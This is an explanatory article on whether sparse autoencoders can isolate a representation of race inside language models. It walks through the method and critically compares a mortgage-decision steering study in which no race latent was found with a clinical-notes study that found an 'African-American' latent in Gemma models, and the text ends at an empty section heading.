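# Can Sparse Autoencoders Locate Race in Language Models? Feature Dictionaries and Distributed Encodings

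## What is a sparse autoencoder, and what would it mean to localise race in one?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a short list of active units out of thousands or millions. Researchers hope that each unit stands for one concept a person could name, such as a bridge or a diagnosis. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks produce their outputs, use these lists to work out what information a model holds at a given moment and which parts of it affect the answer.

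Race is an obvious concept to look for because hospitals increasingly use language models, researchers are testing them on credit decisions, and race should rarely affect the answer in either setting. If one unit represented race, an auditor could monitor it or switch it off. The evidence conflicts on whether such a unit exists. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, changed a model's mortgage decisions by adding a "race" vector to its internal activity, but found no race-related unit with their sparse autoencoders. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, did find such units in clinical text, using autoencoders with the same number of units on an older model family. Judging between these results requires knowing what a unit is and what it would mean to find race in one.

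### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token the model keeps a list of numbers, and every layer reads that list and adds its own result to it. This running total is called the residual stream, a name that comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Earlier layers pass information to later ones only through the residual stream, as Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) note in *Gemma Scope*, the paper that accompanied a large public release of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. So if a late layer uses an applicant's name, the information reached it through the residual stream.

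An activation is the list of numbers a model produces at one token and one layer. In Gemma-2-2B, one of the models in the clinical study, this list has 2,304 entries, according to the experimental set-up in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026). One can picture it as an arrow in a space of 2,304 dimensions.

Most work in this area assumes that a feature, meaning a property of the input that the model represents internally, corresponds to a direction in that space. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, write an activation as a sum in which each feature contributes its direction multiplied by how strongly it is present:

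x = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

The standard example is word arithmetic, in which subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near "queen". *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) looked for this pattern in Gemma-2-2B but at first found mostly noise, partly because the difference between two words' vectors also reflects other differences between the words, including their length. Subtracting the vectors for one group of names from those for another has the same problem, and averaging over many pairs only partly removes it.

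If every feature needed a direction at right angles to all the others, 2,304 dimensions could hold only 2,304 features. A model can hold more by letting the directions overlap a little, which Elhage and colleagues call superposition. In their smallest demonstration, they trained a toy network to squeeze five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When they were rare, it kept more than two, at overlapping angles. This overlap causes interference, in which a feature that is present makes its neighbours look slightly present too. Interference is less of a problem when features are rare, since neighbours seldom turn up together. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how far this carries over to real networks.

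People loosely call any coordinate of an activation a neuron, but Elhage and colleagues use the word only where something in the architecture singles out the coordinates. Nothing should single them out in the residual stream in theory, but something does in practice, and *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* tentatively attributes this to a property of Adam, a common training algorithm. Either way, superposition leaves little reason to expect one neuron per concept, and neurons with a clear meaning do seem to be rare in large language models.

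### Encoder, decoder and the price of a latent

A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to undo this packing. Its encoder turns an activation x, with n entries, into a much longer list f(x), with M entries:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

Its decoder turns the long list back into an approximation of the activation:

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The W's are matrices of learned weights and the b's are learned offsets. Each of the M entries of f(x) is a latent. The value of the entry is the latent's activation strength, and the corresponding column of W_dec is its direction. The decoder multiplies each direction by its strength and adds the results, so its output has the same form as the sum of features above. If activations really are sums of a few feature directions, a network of this shape might recover those directions.

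The full set of latents is the dictionary, and M is its width. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released dictionaries for the Gemma 3 models, in widths from 16k to about a million. The mortgage study later used dictionaries from this release. In the Gemma releases, 16k means 16,384 latents, about seven for every dimension of Gemma-2-2B.

Some authors call latents "features", including Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), who trained dictionaries on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet for *Scaling Monosemanticity*. Both Gemma Scope papers distinguish the two terms. The distinction is essential for race because the dispute is about whether a model can have a feature for which its dictionary has no latent.

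The function σ determines which latents are active. In the Gemma dictionaries it is JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own learned threshold θ. A latent keeps its raw value if that value is above θ, and otherwise its activation is zero. With θ = 0.5, a raw value of 0.9 stays 0.9 and 0.4 becomes 0.

Training adjusts all of this to minimise a loss with two parts:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error, which measures how much of the activation the autoencoder fails to reproduce. On the right, ‖f(x)‖₀ is the number of active latents, known as L0, and λ sets the penalty for each one. Templeton and colleagues used an older penalty, called L1, which depends on how strongly the latents activate instead of how many are active. McDougall and colleagues mostly penalised departures from a target L0, such as 10, 50 or 150. At an L0 of 50, about 0.3% of the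 latents in a 16k dictionary are active for each token.

The loss contains no term for race, or for any other concept. A race latent will appear only if it reduces the squared error by more than it adds to the sparsity penalty. If λ is 1, for example, activating a latent that removes 9 units of squared error lowers the loss, but activating one that removes 0.25 raises it, because the added penalty is larger than the error removed. So a feature that is weak, or rare in the training text, can end up in the reconstruction error, where searching the latents won't find it.

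The dictionaries of Templeton and colleagues explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations, so the leftover could be as much as 35%. Variance may also be the wrong measure, so Lieberum and colleagues put the reconstruction x̂ back into the running model in place of x and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. They suspect that even small errors in the residual stream can do real harm to those predictions. According to both Gemma Scope papers, researchers have not yet agreed on a reliable measure of a dictionary's quality.

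### Spread over neurons, held by one latent

"Race is distributed" can mean two things, and a small example separates them. Take a model with three neurons and three features: a race cue in an applicant's name, credit risk, and location. Give the features these directions, which all have length 1 and stand at right angles to one another:

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
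| Race cue | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Credit risk | 1/3 | −2/3 | 2/3 |
| Location | 2/3 | −1/3 | −2/3 |

An application with credit risk at strength 6 and nothing else produces the activation (2, −4, 4). Adding the race cue at strength 3 changes the activation to (4, −2, 5). Every neuron's value changes, but no single value is enough to reveal the cue. Neuron 1 is now 4, but it would also be 4 for an application with the same credit risk, no race cue, and location at strength 3, whose activation is (4, −5, 2).

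A dictionary with one latent for each feature puts the cue, which is spread across all three neurons, in exactly one latent. The raw value of the race latent is found by multiplying the activation by the race direction, entry by entry, and adding the results. This gives (2·4 − 2·2 + 1·5)/3 = 3 for the application with the cue and 0 for each of the two applications without it.

A different dictionary could have six latents, one pointing up and one pointing down along each neuron's axis, and also reconstruct every activation perfectly. When the race cue appears, the "neuron 1 up" latent rises from 2 to 4, "neuron 2 down" falls from 4 to 2, and "neuron 3 up" rises from 4 to 5. All three latents also respond to credit risk and location. A researcher who ranked the latents by how much they differ between the two groups would find none that is specific to race, even though the model has a clean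 race direction.

In this toy case, the sparsity penalty makes training less likely to settle on the six-latent dictionary. With λ at 1, the penalty for the application with the race cue is 3 in that dictionary and 2 in the one with a race latent. Real dictionaries have to cover far more features and cannot reconstruct everything, so the toy result may not hold for them.

Features can also interfere with one another. If a fourth feature, income, points straight along neuron 1, it cannot be at right angles to all of the other three, because the space has only three dimensions. Income at strength 3 then gives the race latent a raw value of 2 with no race cue present. A threshold of 2.5 removes this false positive but also misses a real race cue of strength 2. Overlaps can be much smaller in thousands of dimensions, but raising the threshold still trades fewer false positives for more missed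 cues.

Tripathy and Buckmann suggest, as one explanation of their failed search, that the model distributes demographic information across many features. This explains the failure only if "features" means latents, because race is ordinarily spread over all the neurons, and sparse autoencoders exist to handle that. Showing that a race vector has many non-zero entries doesn't support the explanation either, because a single latent can capture such a vector, as it does in the example, where the race cue adds (2, 2, 1).

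### Reading activations and changing them

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property, such as a patient's recorded race, from activations or latents. If the probe succeeds, the activations or latents contain information about that property. Researchers need an intervention to test whether the model uses that information.

Ablation sets a latent or a direction to zero, then runs the rest of the model to see how its behaviour changes. In the example, zeroing the race latent turns (4, −2, 5) back into (2, −4, 4). With a real dictionary, rebuilding the activation from its latents also discards the reconstruction error, so a careful experimenter either adds the error back or separately measures the effect of discarding it.

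Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. For example, a researcher could run the same mortgage application under two names, copy the activation at one layer and token position from the first run into the second, and check whether the second run's decision changes to match the first. If it does, the activation at that layer and position holds the information that changed the decision.

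Steering adds a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs. The vector can come from the data, without any dictionary. Tripathy and Buckmann took pairs of applications that differed only in the name, subtracted the activation for the white-associated name from the one for the Black-associated name, and averaged over all pairs. The result is the difference vector μ, and they steered with it as follows:

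h̃ = h + d·α·μ

Here h is the original activation, d is +1 or −1 depending on the direction of the push, and α sets the size of the push. In the three-neuron example, μ is (2, 2, 1), and adding it once to (2, −4, 4) gives the activation of the application with the race cue. Adding larger multiples can produce activations that no real prompt would produce.

The vector can also come from a dictionary. Ahsan and Wallace raised the strength of one latent by a multiple of the largest activation in the list, decoded the altered list, and let the model continue from there. The two kinds of steering can produce similar outputs, but only this one gives evidence about a latent.

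### Four tests of localisation

A dictionary localises race if one latent represents it. This claim has four testable parts: the latent predicts race, the text that activates it is about race, changing the latent changes the model's output, and the change does not affect unrelated behaviour.

The standard score for prediction is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly drawn input from one group activates the latent more strongly than a randomly drawn input from the other, with ties counting half. Chance scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. One latent's score is most informative when compared with the score of many latents used together. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* evaluates dictionaries on 113 classification tasks with probes that may use only 1, 2 or 5 latents, and the same approach would suit race. Race is localised if one latent predicts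 it nearly as well as five hundred do, and it is more distributed the more accuracy improves as latents are added.

A latent can predict race without representing it. For example, it might activate on a disease that is more common in one group, or on the name of a county. To work out what a latent represents, researchers read the passages that activate it most strongly, or have another language model read them. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus use a written rubric to rate roughly 1,000 activations for each of several latents. Strong activations matched the proposed descriptions well, but weak ones matched less well. For instance, the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge also activated weakly on other San Francisco landmarks.

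The description depends on what text one looks at, too. Ahsan and Wallace came across a latent whose public label was "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" and which, in hospital notes, fired on heart-valve replacements. Anyone who searches ready-made labels for words to do with race could overlook a race latent in just this way. (A race latent is one that gets through both of these checks: its activation tracks a racial group, and its activating text concerns that group.)

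Even a clear race latent might not affect the answer, because the model could ignore the information or use a copy of it carried by other latents. This is why localising race also requires that changing the latent changes the output. Templeton and colleagues tested whether changing their latents changed the output, and whether the concept was present when a latent fired. They had more trouble with the converse, whether a latent fires reliably when the concept is present. The converse matters a great deal for race, because a latent that responds only to the words "African American" may match its label exactly and still miss nearly every applicant.

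It also matters whether the intervention leaves unrelated behaviour intact, because almost any activation will change the output if pushed hard enough. A vector that makes a model reject every applicant will reverse many approvals but has nothing to do with race. Ahsan and Wallace guarded against a cruder version of this problem when they chose how hard to steer. They divided the share of "Yes" answers by the text's perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under another language model, so that steering that produced gibberish would score badly. A mortgage study could use a stricter test, such as whether approvals still rise with credit score at the same rate after the intervention.

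A latent can pass some of these tests and fail others. For example, one that fires on a single surname could be about race and affect the model's decisions without changing anything else, yet predict the race of almost nobody in the sample. All four results also apply only to the dictionary and layer tested, so a failure is not enough to draw a conclusion about the model.

### How race gets into the prompt

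A language model receives only text about an applicant or a patient, and the experimenter decides which part of that text stands for race.

The most direct way to indicate race in a prompt is to state it. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance (2025)* describes a mortgage prompt with a line for race that reads either "white" or "Black". In some of their experiments, Ahsan and Wallace similarly inserted "African-American" into the opening of a clinical note and made a matching white version. Such prompts clearly name the group, but a latent that responds to them may be tracking the label itself, and real files often lack one.

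Using names to indicate race is the older method. *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment (2026)*, a study of language models in housing search, traces it to field experiments on discrimination, above all Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), who varied the perceived race of the name on a résumé. Tripathy and Buckmann followed that design, using 15 names associated with Black Americans and 15 associated with white Americans across 1,500 pairs of otherwise identical applications. A name conveys perceived race, but it may also convey class, age or region. Because the applications are synthetic, there are no real applicants whose race could differ from the one their name suggests.

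In clinical notes, race belongs to a real person. Ahsan and Wallace searched through the latents using discharge summaries of patients who had reported their race as white or as Black/African-American. Only 4.3% of the notes mentioned race, so a probe on them has to rely mostly on indirect cues, such as diagnoses and social history. A latent may therefore predict race by tracking an illness or a circumstance that is more common in one group.

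All of these cues are proxies for a social category, and in the mortgage and clinical studies they cover only the contrast between Black and white. Different cues may also activate different latents. A latent that activates on the words "African American" in a hospital note may not activate on a first name in a loan application, so the same dictionary could pass all four tests with one cue and fail at prediction with another.

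## What did the mortgage study find when it searched for race features?

Tripathy and Buckmann, who work at the Bank of England, used applicants' names as a proxy for race and kept everything else about each applicant fixed. Their paper is a preliminary draft dated May 18, 2026, and it gives their own views, not the Bank's. Most of it is about whether information about race can change mortgage decisions inside a model whose decisions look fair. The search for race latents is limited to one short subsection near the end and a figure in the appendix, but all of the draft's conclusions about sparse autoencoders depend on it.

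### Equal approval rates

The main experiments use Gemma-3-12B-IT, a 48-layer model from Google. "IT" stands for instruction-tuned, meaning that after the initial training on text, Google trained the model further to follow instructions and avoid harmful or biased answers. Each prompt tells the model to act as an expert mortgage underwriter, then lists an applicant's name, credit score bracket, income, requested loan, loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a share of the property's value) and county. The model must reply "A" to approve or "B" to deny.

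The study used 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications, identical except that one has a Black-associated name and the other a white-associated name. Incomes range from $40,000 to $150,000 and loans from $200,000 to $1 million, across 20 credit score brackets and 10 US counties. Tripathy and Buckmann blocked every reply except A and B so that the model always gave a clear decision. A language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and the decision is whichever letter has the higher logit. The gap between the two logits measures how strongly the model favored that letter.

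The model approved 409 of the white-associated applications (27.27%) and 407 of the Black-associated ones (27.13%). Its decisions differed within only 22 pairs. It approved just the white-associated version in 12 of them and just the Black-associated version in 10. McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs with different decisions, gave p = 0.83. If names made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 10 would occur about 83% of the time.

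Approval counts could hide a model that leans against one group without often crossing the line, so Tripathy and Buckmann also compared the logit gaps. A regression that controlled for the other details in the application found no significant racial difference in either the decisions or the gaps at any level of credit score. Nor was the model answering at random, since approvals rose steadily with credit scores above about 600. (The version of Gemma without instruction tuning approved everyone.)

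### How the difference grows

To see what the names did inside the model, Tripathy and Buckmann read the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. They computed the difference vector separately for each layer l, over all N pairs:

μ_l = (1/N) Σᵢ (h_l(i, Black) − h_l(i, white))

Both versions of a prompt end in the same token, so the vector starts at zero. It can grow only because attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, brings some from the name to the end of the prompt. Its length rose to about 1,200 in the second-to-last layer, then dropped to about 8 in the last one. Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that the model amplifies a demographic signal through its layers and flattens it at the end, as a kind of fail-safe.

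It is less clear that the model amplifies the signal, because whole activations also get longer with depth. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) measured an average length of about 940 in the first layer of a 46-layer Gemma model and 42,900 in the last. The Alignment Forum post *residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* describes the same pattern in a range of language models. Each layer also rescales its input before using it, so an activation's direction matters far more to the next layer than its length does, as *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) explains. The difference therefore matters relative to the size of the activation, and by Tripathy and Buckmann's own figures it was about 1% at both layer 24 and layer 46. This shows that the model kept the signal in proportion to the rest of the activation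 over that stretch, but not that it amplified the signal.

The drop to 8 may also have a mundane cause. Tripathy and Buckmann ran the model through Hugging Face's Transformers software, and Hugging Face's *Model outputs* says that some models normalise the last hidden state before returning it. A copy of Hugging Face's code for Gemma 2, the previous generation, normalises the last vector it stores. If the Gemma 3 code works the same way and the study used that vector, rescaling would have shrunk the difference along with the rest of the activation, and a fail-safe would not be needed to explain the drop. The draft does not specify which vector the study used.

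### Steering the decisions

Tripathy and Buckmann tested whether the difference between the two groups' activations affects the model's answer. They multiplied the difference vector by a strength α and used it to steer the model toward either the Black-associated or the white-associated average. They drew 100 pairs of applications at random and steered at every second layer, with values of α up to 40. Before steering, the model had approved 32 of the white-associated applications and 31 of the Black-associated ones.

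Pushing the 32 approved white-associated applications toward the Black-associated average at layers 18 to 24 turned almost all of them into denials once the push reached 40 times the average difference between the groups (α = 40). The same push had little effect in early or late layers.

The effect was lopsided, in that pushing denied applications in either direction produced hardly any approvals, whichever group the name belonged to. Tripathy and Buckmann interpret this as a directional bias, but the comparison mixes up race with the kind of decision being reversed. The model denied about two thirds of these applications, and some of those denials may have been too firm for a push of this size to overturn. Matching approvals and denials by their logit gaps would help separate the effect of race from that of decision type. A cleaner comparison is to push approved Black-associated applications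 toward the white-associated average. Tripathy and Buckmann say in general terms that steering is markedly weaker when both the group and the direction are reversed, but their discussion of the individual conditions describes only denials.

The difference vector was longest in the late layers, but steering with it there did nothing. Tripathy and Buckmann therefore took the vectors from layers 40, 42, 44 and 46 and added them at layer 24, which they call cross-layer steering. The vector from layer 46 flipped all 32 approvals at an α of only 10. The vectors from layers 44 and 46 also flipped a larger share of approvals than layer 24's own vector did. This is evidence that the late difference is more than accumulated noise. It is weaker evidence of how strong the signal is, because the late vectors are much longer than layer 24's, so the same α gives a bigger push. Shortening them to the length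 of layer 24's vector would have shown whether their direction was any more effective.

Any two sets of names might produce a vector that disrupts decisions, so the study includes a placebo in which both names in a pair come from the same racial group. These vectors were much shorter, in absolute terms and relative to the activations, and flipped far fewer approvals. Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that ordinary variation between names cannot explain the main result.

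The strength of the placebo test depends on how the names were assigned. If both names in each pair came at random from one list, their differences would mostly cancel in the average, and the vector would be short whatever the names conveyed. Splitting the list into two fixed halves would avoid this. The steering also did not correct for vector length, so the shorter placebo vectors had a weaker effect at the same α. Finally, a within-race comparison cannot rule out that the lists for the two races differ systematically in something besides race, such as the social class the names suggest or how common they are.

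Results were mixed in two other models, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Both also treated the two groups alike across the 1,500 pairs, and in both the difference vector grew with depth. Steering worked in Qwen2.5, but in later layers than in Gemma, and it worked best on applications with Black-associated names, the reverse of the pattern in Gemma. In Llama-3.1, steering did not reliably flip decisions. At the layers where it had an effect, the model put less than half of its probability on A and B combined, so it was no longer really answering the question. Tripathy and Buckmann suspect that the model's smaller size caused the failure, and they don't treat it as a sign of robustness.

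In further experiments on Gemma, rewording the prompt and fine-tuning a tiny part of the model each opened a racial gap in approvals.

### The search for race latents

Steering showed that the activations hold something that depends on the group of names and can change a decision. Tripathy and Buckmann then looked for latents that represent it, using Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries with 16k latents at layers 12, 24, 31 and 41. For each latent j they ran a regression of its activation strength across the applications, which in outline is:

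strength_ij = a_j + b_j·Black_i + controls_i + error_ij

Black_i is 1 if application i has a Black-associated name and 0 otherwise. The controls are credit score, loan-to-value ratio, income, loan amount and county. The coefficient b_j estimates how much more strongly latent j activates when the name is Black-associated, holding the controls constant. Tripathy and Buckmann ranked the latents by the absolute size of b_j, so that a latent that responds to white-associated names could also rank first.

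None of the top latents had a racial meaning. Some activated differently for the two versions of an application, but their concepts were unrelated to race. The search was for latents that pass the first two of the four tests for localisation, which concern prediction and meaning. None passed the second, so the search stopped there, with no candidate latent to change.

Tripathy and Buckmann offer two possible explanations. The dispersion explanation is that the model spreads demographic information across many features, which makes it hard for a sparse autoencoder to isolate. The width explanation is that 16k latents may be too few to capture this kind of information.

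They first present these as open possibilities, then lean toward dispersion. In the next paragraph of the paper, they suggest that the encoding may be distributed and that methods such as sparse autoencoders may miss what steering can detect. In their literature review, they go further and list among the paper's contributions the finding that the representations are spread across a subspace (a set of several directions) and resist localisation. But the search gives no reason to prefer dispersion to the possibility that the dictionary was too small, which would have produced the same list of irrelevant latents. The steering results don't favour dispersion either, because each push used a single direction, and a single latent can have any direction.

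The draft does not report a comparison between the difference vector μ at layer 24 and the directions of the 16,384 latents, which lie in the same space. This quick check could have shown whether any one direction is close to μ, or how many are needed to rebuild it. A close match would have pointed to a candidate that the ranking had missed.

### What the search could have missed

The ranking could have placed a race latent too low to be found. Both versions of an application share all the controls, so if every pair enters the regression, b_j is the average difference in strength between the Black-associated and white-associated versions. Ranking by b_j therefore favours latents that activate strongly for any reason. Suppose one latent tracks loan paperwork, varies between 300 and 500 across applications, and averages 6 higher for Black-associated names, while another is always 0 for white-associated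 names and 4 for Black-associated ones. The paperwork latent ranks higher, with a coefficient of 6 against 4, although it barely predicts race and the other latent predicts it perfectly. Ranking by AUROC, or dividing each coefficient by how much the latent normally varies, would reverse the order. Whether the search missed a race latent this way depends on how much the strengths of real latents differ and how far down the list it went.

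The choice of token position probably matters too. The dictionary analysis appears to use only the last token, like the rest of the study's internal analysis. That is a sensible place to study the decision, since the model makes it there, but a less obvious place to look for a latent about names. The applicant's name comes first in the application, followed by the financial details, the task and the format instructions. A latent might activate on the name but be inactive by the last token, where the model is about to output a letter. Searching at the name tokens would have required no new prompts or dictionaries.

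Of the four layers searched, only layer 24 lies in the range where steering changed decisions. Layer 12 comes before that range, and layers 31 and 41 come after it. The two later layers were still reasonable places to look for race, because vectors from similar or greater depth flipped decisions when moved to layer 24. The four layers also have the fullest selection of dictionaries trained by McDougall and colleagues. But the release includes dictionaries of 16k and 256k latents for all the other layers too, so the study could have searched layers 18 to 23 in the same way.

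The width explanation was just as easy to test. For the four layers in the study, McDougall and colleagues released residual stream dictionaries with 16k, 64k, 256k and about a million latents. Tripathy and Buckmann report results only for 16k, the smallest. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends 262k latents (the 256k size above) to most people who want to find features linked to a behaviour, and adds that 16k and 65k may also be useful. The instructions for a smaller model in the same family, Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, generally recommend 64k or 256k. Google DeepMind (2025) announced the release in December, five months before the date on the draft.

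The dictionaries' L0 target could matter as well as their width. The 16k dictionaries for these layers come in versions with different L0 targets, and the draft does not specify which it used. At the lowest target, 10, a dictionary represents the model's whole state at the end of a mortgage application with about ten latents, which leaves little room for a faint trace of the applicant's name.

The trace is faint. Training minimises squared error, and a difference 1% as long as an activation has 0.01% of its squared length, so omitting it adds little error. The two versions of an application will usually differ by more than this average, but a signal of this size could still fall below the thresholds of all the relevant latents and end up in the reconstruction error. That would be a third explanation, distinct from dispersion across latents, and a wider dictionary might or might not fix it.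 One could test it by reconstructing both versions of every application from their latents and measuring how much of μ survives. Tripathy and Buckmann don't report how well the dictionaries reconstructed their prompts.

The draft doesn't check whether the method can find a variable that clearly drives the decisions, such as credit score. Credit score is in every prompt, so the same regression and ranking, run for credit score, should produce latents related to credit or risk. The failure to find race would be more informative if they did. Otherwise, the problem would be the dictionaries or the procedure, and the result would have little to do with race. The draft also doesn't include a version of the prompt that states the applicant's race outright, which would have been another useful check.

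The negative result rests entirely on one appendix figure, which shows the top latents at each layer. Tripathy and Buckmann do not explain how they worked out what each latent means. Ready-made labels can mislead at this step, as with the "vehicle maintenance" latent that activated on heart valves. They also did not apply any dictionary to Llama-3.1 or Qwen2.5, although steering changed decisions in those models too. A second search there could have shown whether the failure was specific to Gemma.

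## Which searches have found race features?

The most detailed successful search used hospital records. Ahsan and Wallace used dictionaries of 16k latents, the same width that failed in the mortgage study, to look for race in two Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In both models, the latent that best predicted whether a patient was Black was about African-American ethnicity. They presented the work at ICLR 2026, a peer-reviewed machine learning conference, so it has had more scrutiny than the mortgage draft.

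### The search through discharge summaries

The notes came from MIMIC-III, a research database of records from a Boston hospital. Ahsan and Wallace took one discharge summary for each adult patient in the two groups. They ran the notes through the instruction-tuned version of each model and applied a dictionary at the middle layer (layer 12 in the smaller model and layer 20 in the larger). Lieberum and colleagues had trained these dictionaries on the base versions of the models.

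A dictionary gives one list of strengths per token, but each patient has only one recorded race, so the probe needed one list per note. For each latent j, Ahsan and Wallace kept the highest strength it reached at any token t:

z_j = max_t f_j(h_t)

Here h_t is the activation at token t. If a latent has strengths of 0, 0, 7, 0 and 0 over five tokens, its score is the maximum, 7. Averaging would give 1.4, and reading only the last token would give 0. Taking the maximum therefore suits a latent that activates on one word in a long note.

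They then trained a probe to predict race from all the scores together. The probe was a logistic regression, which gives each latent a weight w_j and turns the weighted sum into a probability:

P(Black) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + Σ_j w_j z_j)))

Training included an L1 penalty, which grows with the total size of the weights and drives most of them to zero, so a latent keeps a sizeable weight only if it helps separate the two groups in a way the other latents don't. The mortgage regressions, by contrast, used one latent at a time.

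In each model, the latent with the largest weight was one for the term "African-American", which Ahsan and Wallace call the Black latent. None of the other latents in the top five concerned race. In the 2B model, they covered medication and patient interactions, diagnoses, conditions of old age such as dementia, and people in authority. Without the Black latent, the list would resemble Tripathy and Buckmann's, with latents that vary with race but represent something else.

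On its own, the Black latent had an AUROC of 0.63 in the 2B model and 0.72 in the 9B model. The 9B latent therefore ranks a Black patient's note above a white patient's about 72% of the time, with ties counting half. This is well above chance but far too low to identify an individual patient's race.

Although only 4.3% of the notes mention race, those could be a large share of the notes about Black patients. For a latent that is simply on or off, the AUROC is:

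0.5 + (share of Black patients' notes that activate it − share of white patients' notes that activate it) / 2

Suppose one note in ten is about a Black patient and all the mentions of race are in those notes. Then 43% of Black patients' notes mention race, and a latent that activates only on these mentions has an AUROC of 0.715. If mentions are equally common for both groups, a latent that activates only on mentions of Black patients has an AUROC of about 0.52. Ahsan and Wallace don't report how many patients or mentions each group had, so explicit mentions could account for very little of the 9B latent's score or for nearly all of it. Recalculating the AUROC without the notes that mention race would show how much they contribute.

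They also don't report an AUROC for the full probe, so readers can't tell whether the Black latent holds most of the dictionary's information about race or only a small part.

### What the Black latent activates on

For each model, Ahsan and Wallace show ten passages that strongly activate the Black latent. In both sets, four passages state that someone is Black or African-American. The other six for the 2B model concern high blood pressure in pregnancy (two passages), preterm labour, a son in prison, cocaine use, and gunshot wounds from an altercation with the police. For the 9B model, three are about uterine fibroids and three are about gunshot wounds.

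Some of these associations reflect medical facts, since fibroids and high blood pressure in pregnancy are more common among Black patients. Ahsan and Wallace think the passages about prison, cocaine and violence reflect stigmatising associations that the models have learned.

The passages alone do not quite establish that. A model processes the word "cocaine" in the context of all the preceding text, so an earlier mention of the patient's race could have kept the latent active. Running the sentence without the rest of the note would rule this out. However, the models do make the association in text they generate. When Ahsan and Wallace prompted the 2B model to invent patients with a history of cocaine abuse, 88% of those patients were Black.

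They could not find an equivalent latent for white patients at the middle layer of either model. The candidates activated on any use of the word "white", including in "white blood cell". For their later experiments they took white latents from layer 19 of the 2B model and layer 31 of the 9B model, and they don't know why they found none in the middle layers. So a search at one layer could find a latent for one group and miss the other, even with the same notes and models.

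### Rewriting the labels

Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts dictionaries, provides ready-made descriptions of latents. Its page for the dictionary used with the 2B model, *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, lists the dataset as a version of the Pile, a large collection of general text. A description that fits general text can be badly wrong for hospital text. Besides the "vehicle maintenance" latent that activated on heart valves, Ahsan and Wallace found one labeled as highway development that activated on "bypass" and other blood-flow terms. Another, labeled as stock management, activated on scheduling and discharge.

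Ahsan and Wallace therefore had another language model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, write new descriptions of the latents from the clinical notes. For each latent, they gave the model the ten passages that activated it most strongly and ten that did not activate it. They then scored each description on how well it distinguished activating passages from others, using passages with strong, moderate and weak activations.

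The new descriptions fit the notes better, but some were still wrong or incomplete. One latent was described as "Russian ethnicity or speaking Russian", and only a manual check showed that it activated on any ethnicity. The 2B Black latent's description mentions only the term "African-American" and omits prison, cocaine and gunshot wounds. An auditor who relied on it would conclude that the latent activates only on stated race.

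Human experts would not necessarily label latents better. Metzger, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, give the example of a latent that activates on "chest pain", "ST segment" and "troponin". One physician might label it "myocardial infarction" and another "unstable angina". They recommend keeping every reviewer's label and reporting how much the reviewers agree.

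### Steering with the Black latent

Ahsan and Wallace tested whether the Black latent affects the models' answers by raising its strength while each model processed 500 accounts of hospital stays. They asked the model whether the patient was at risk of becoming belligerent, and instructed it to state the patient's race first, then answer "Yes" or "No" and explain why.

| Model | Latent steered | Change in share of "Yes" answers | Share of outputs naming that race |
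|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Black | +0.51 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-2-2B | White | −0.01 | 0.80 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Black | +0.80 | 0.78 |
| Gemma-2-9B | White | +0.09 | 1.00 |

In one example, the 2B model first wrote that the note did not mention race, and answered "No". After steering, it gave the patient's race as African American, answered "Yes", and cited stress, anxiety and medication for a mental health condition. Ahsan and Wallace searched the reasoning in all the steered outputs for words such as "African", "Black" and "racial", and found none. The models named a race because the prompt required it, but never gave it as a reason, even though raising the Black latent had changed their answers.

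The size of the increase is a poor measure of how much race matters in ordinary use. Ahsan and Wallace chose the steering strength on 100 separate accounts, using a score that increases with "Yes" answers. This method tends to select the strength with the largest effect that still leaves the text readable.

The white latents are a partial control for this. In the 9B model, Ahsan and Wallace used a steering factor of 0.9 for the white latent and only 0.06 for the Black one, yet the white latent hardly raised the share of "Yes" answers. The two latents came from different layers, which makes the comparison less clean.

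The Black latent also activates on gunshot wounds and fights with the police, so raising it could make a patient seem violent directly, without the model inferring anything from race. In the 9B model, the share of "Yes" answers rose by 80 percentage points while only 78% of outputs named the patient as Black, so at least a few answers changed without the racial label. One could separate the two effects by changing only the race stated in the note and asking the same question about belligerence. Ahsan and Wallace changed the stated race in later tests, but they asked different questions.

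### Removing race to reduce bias

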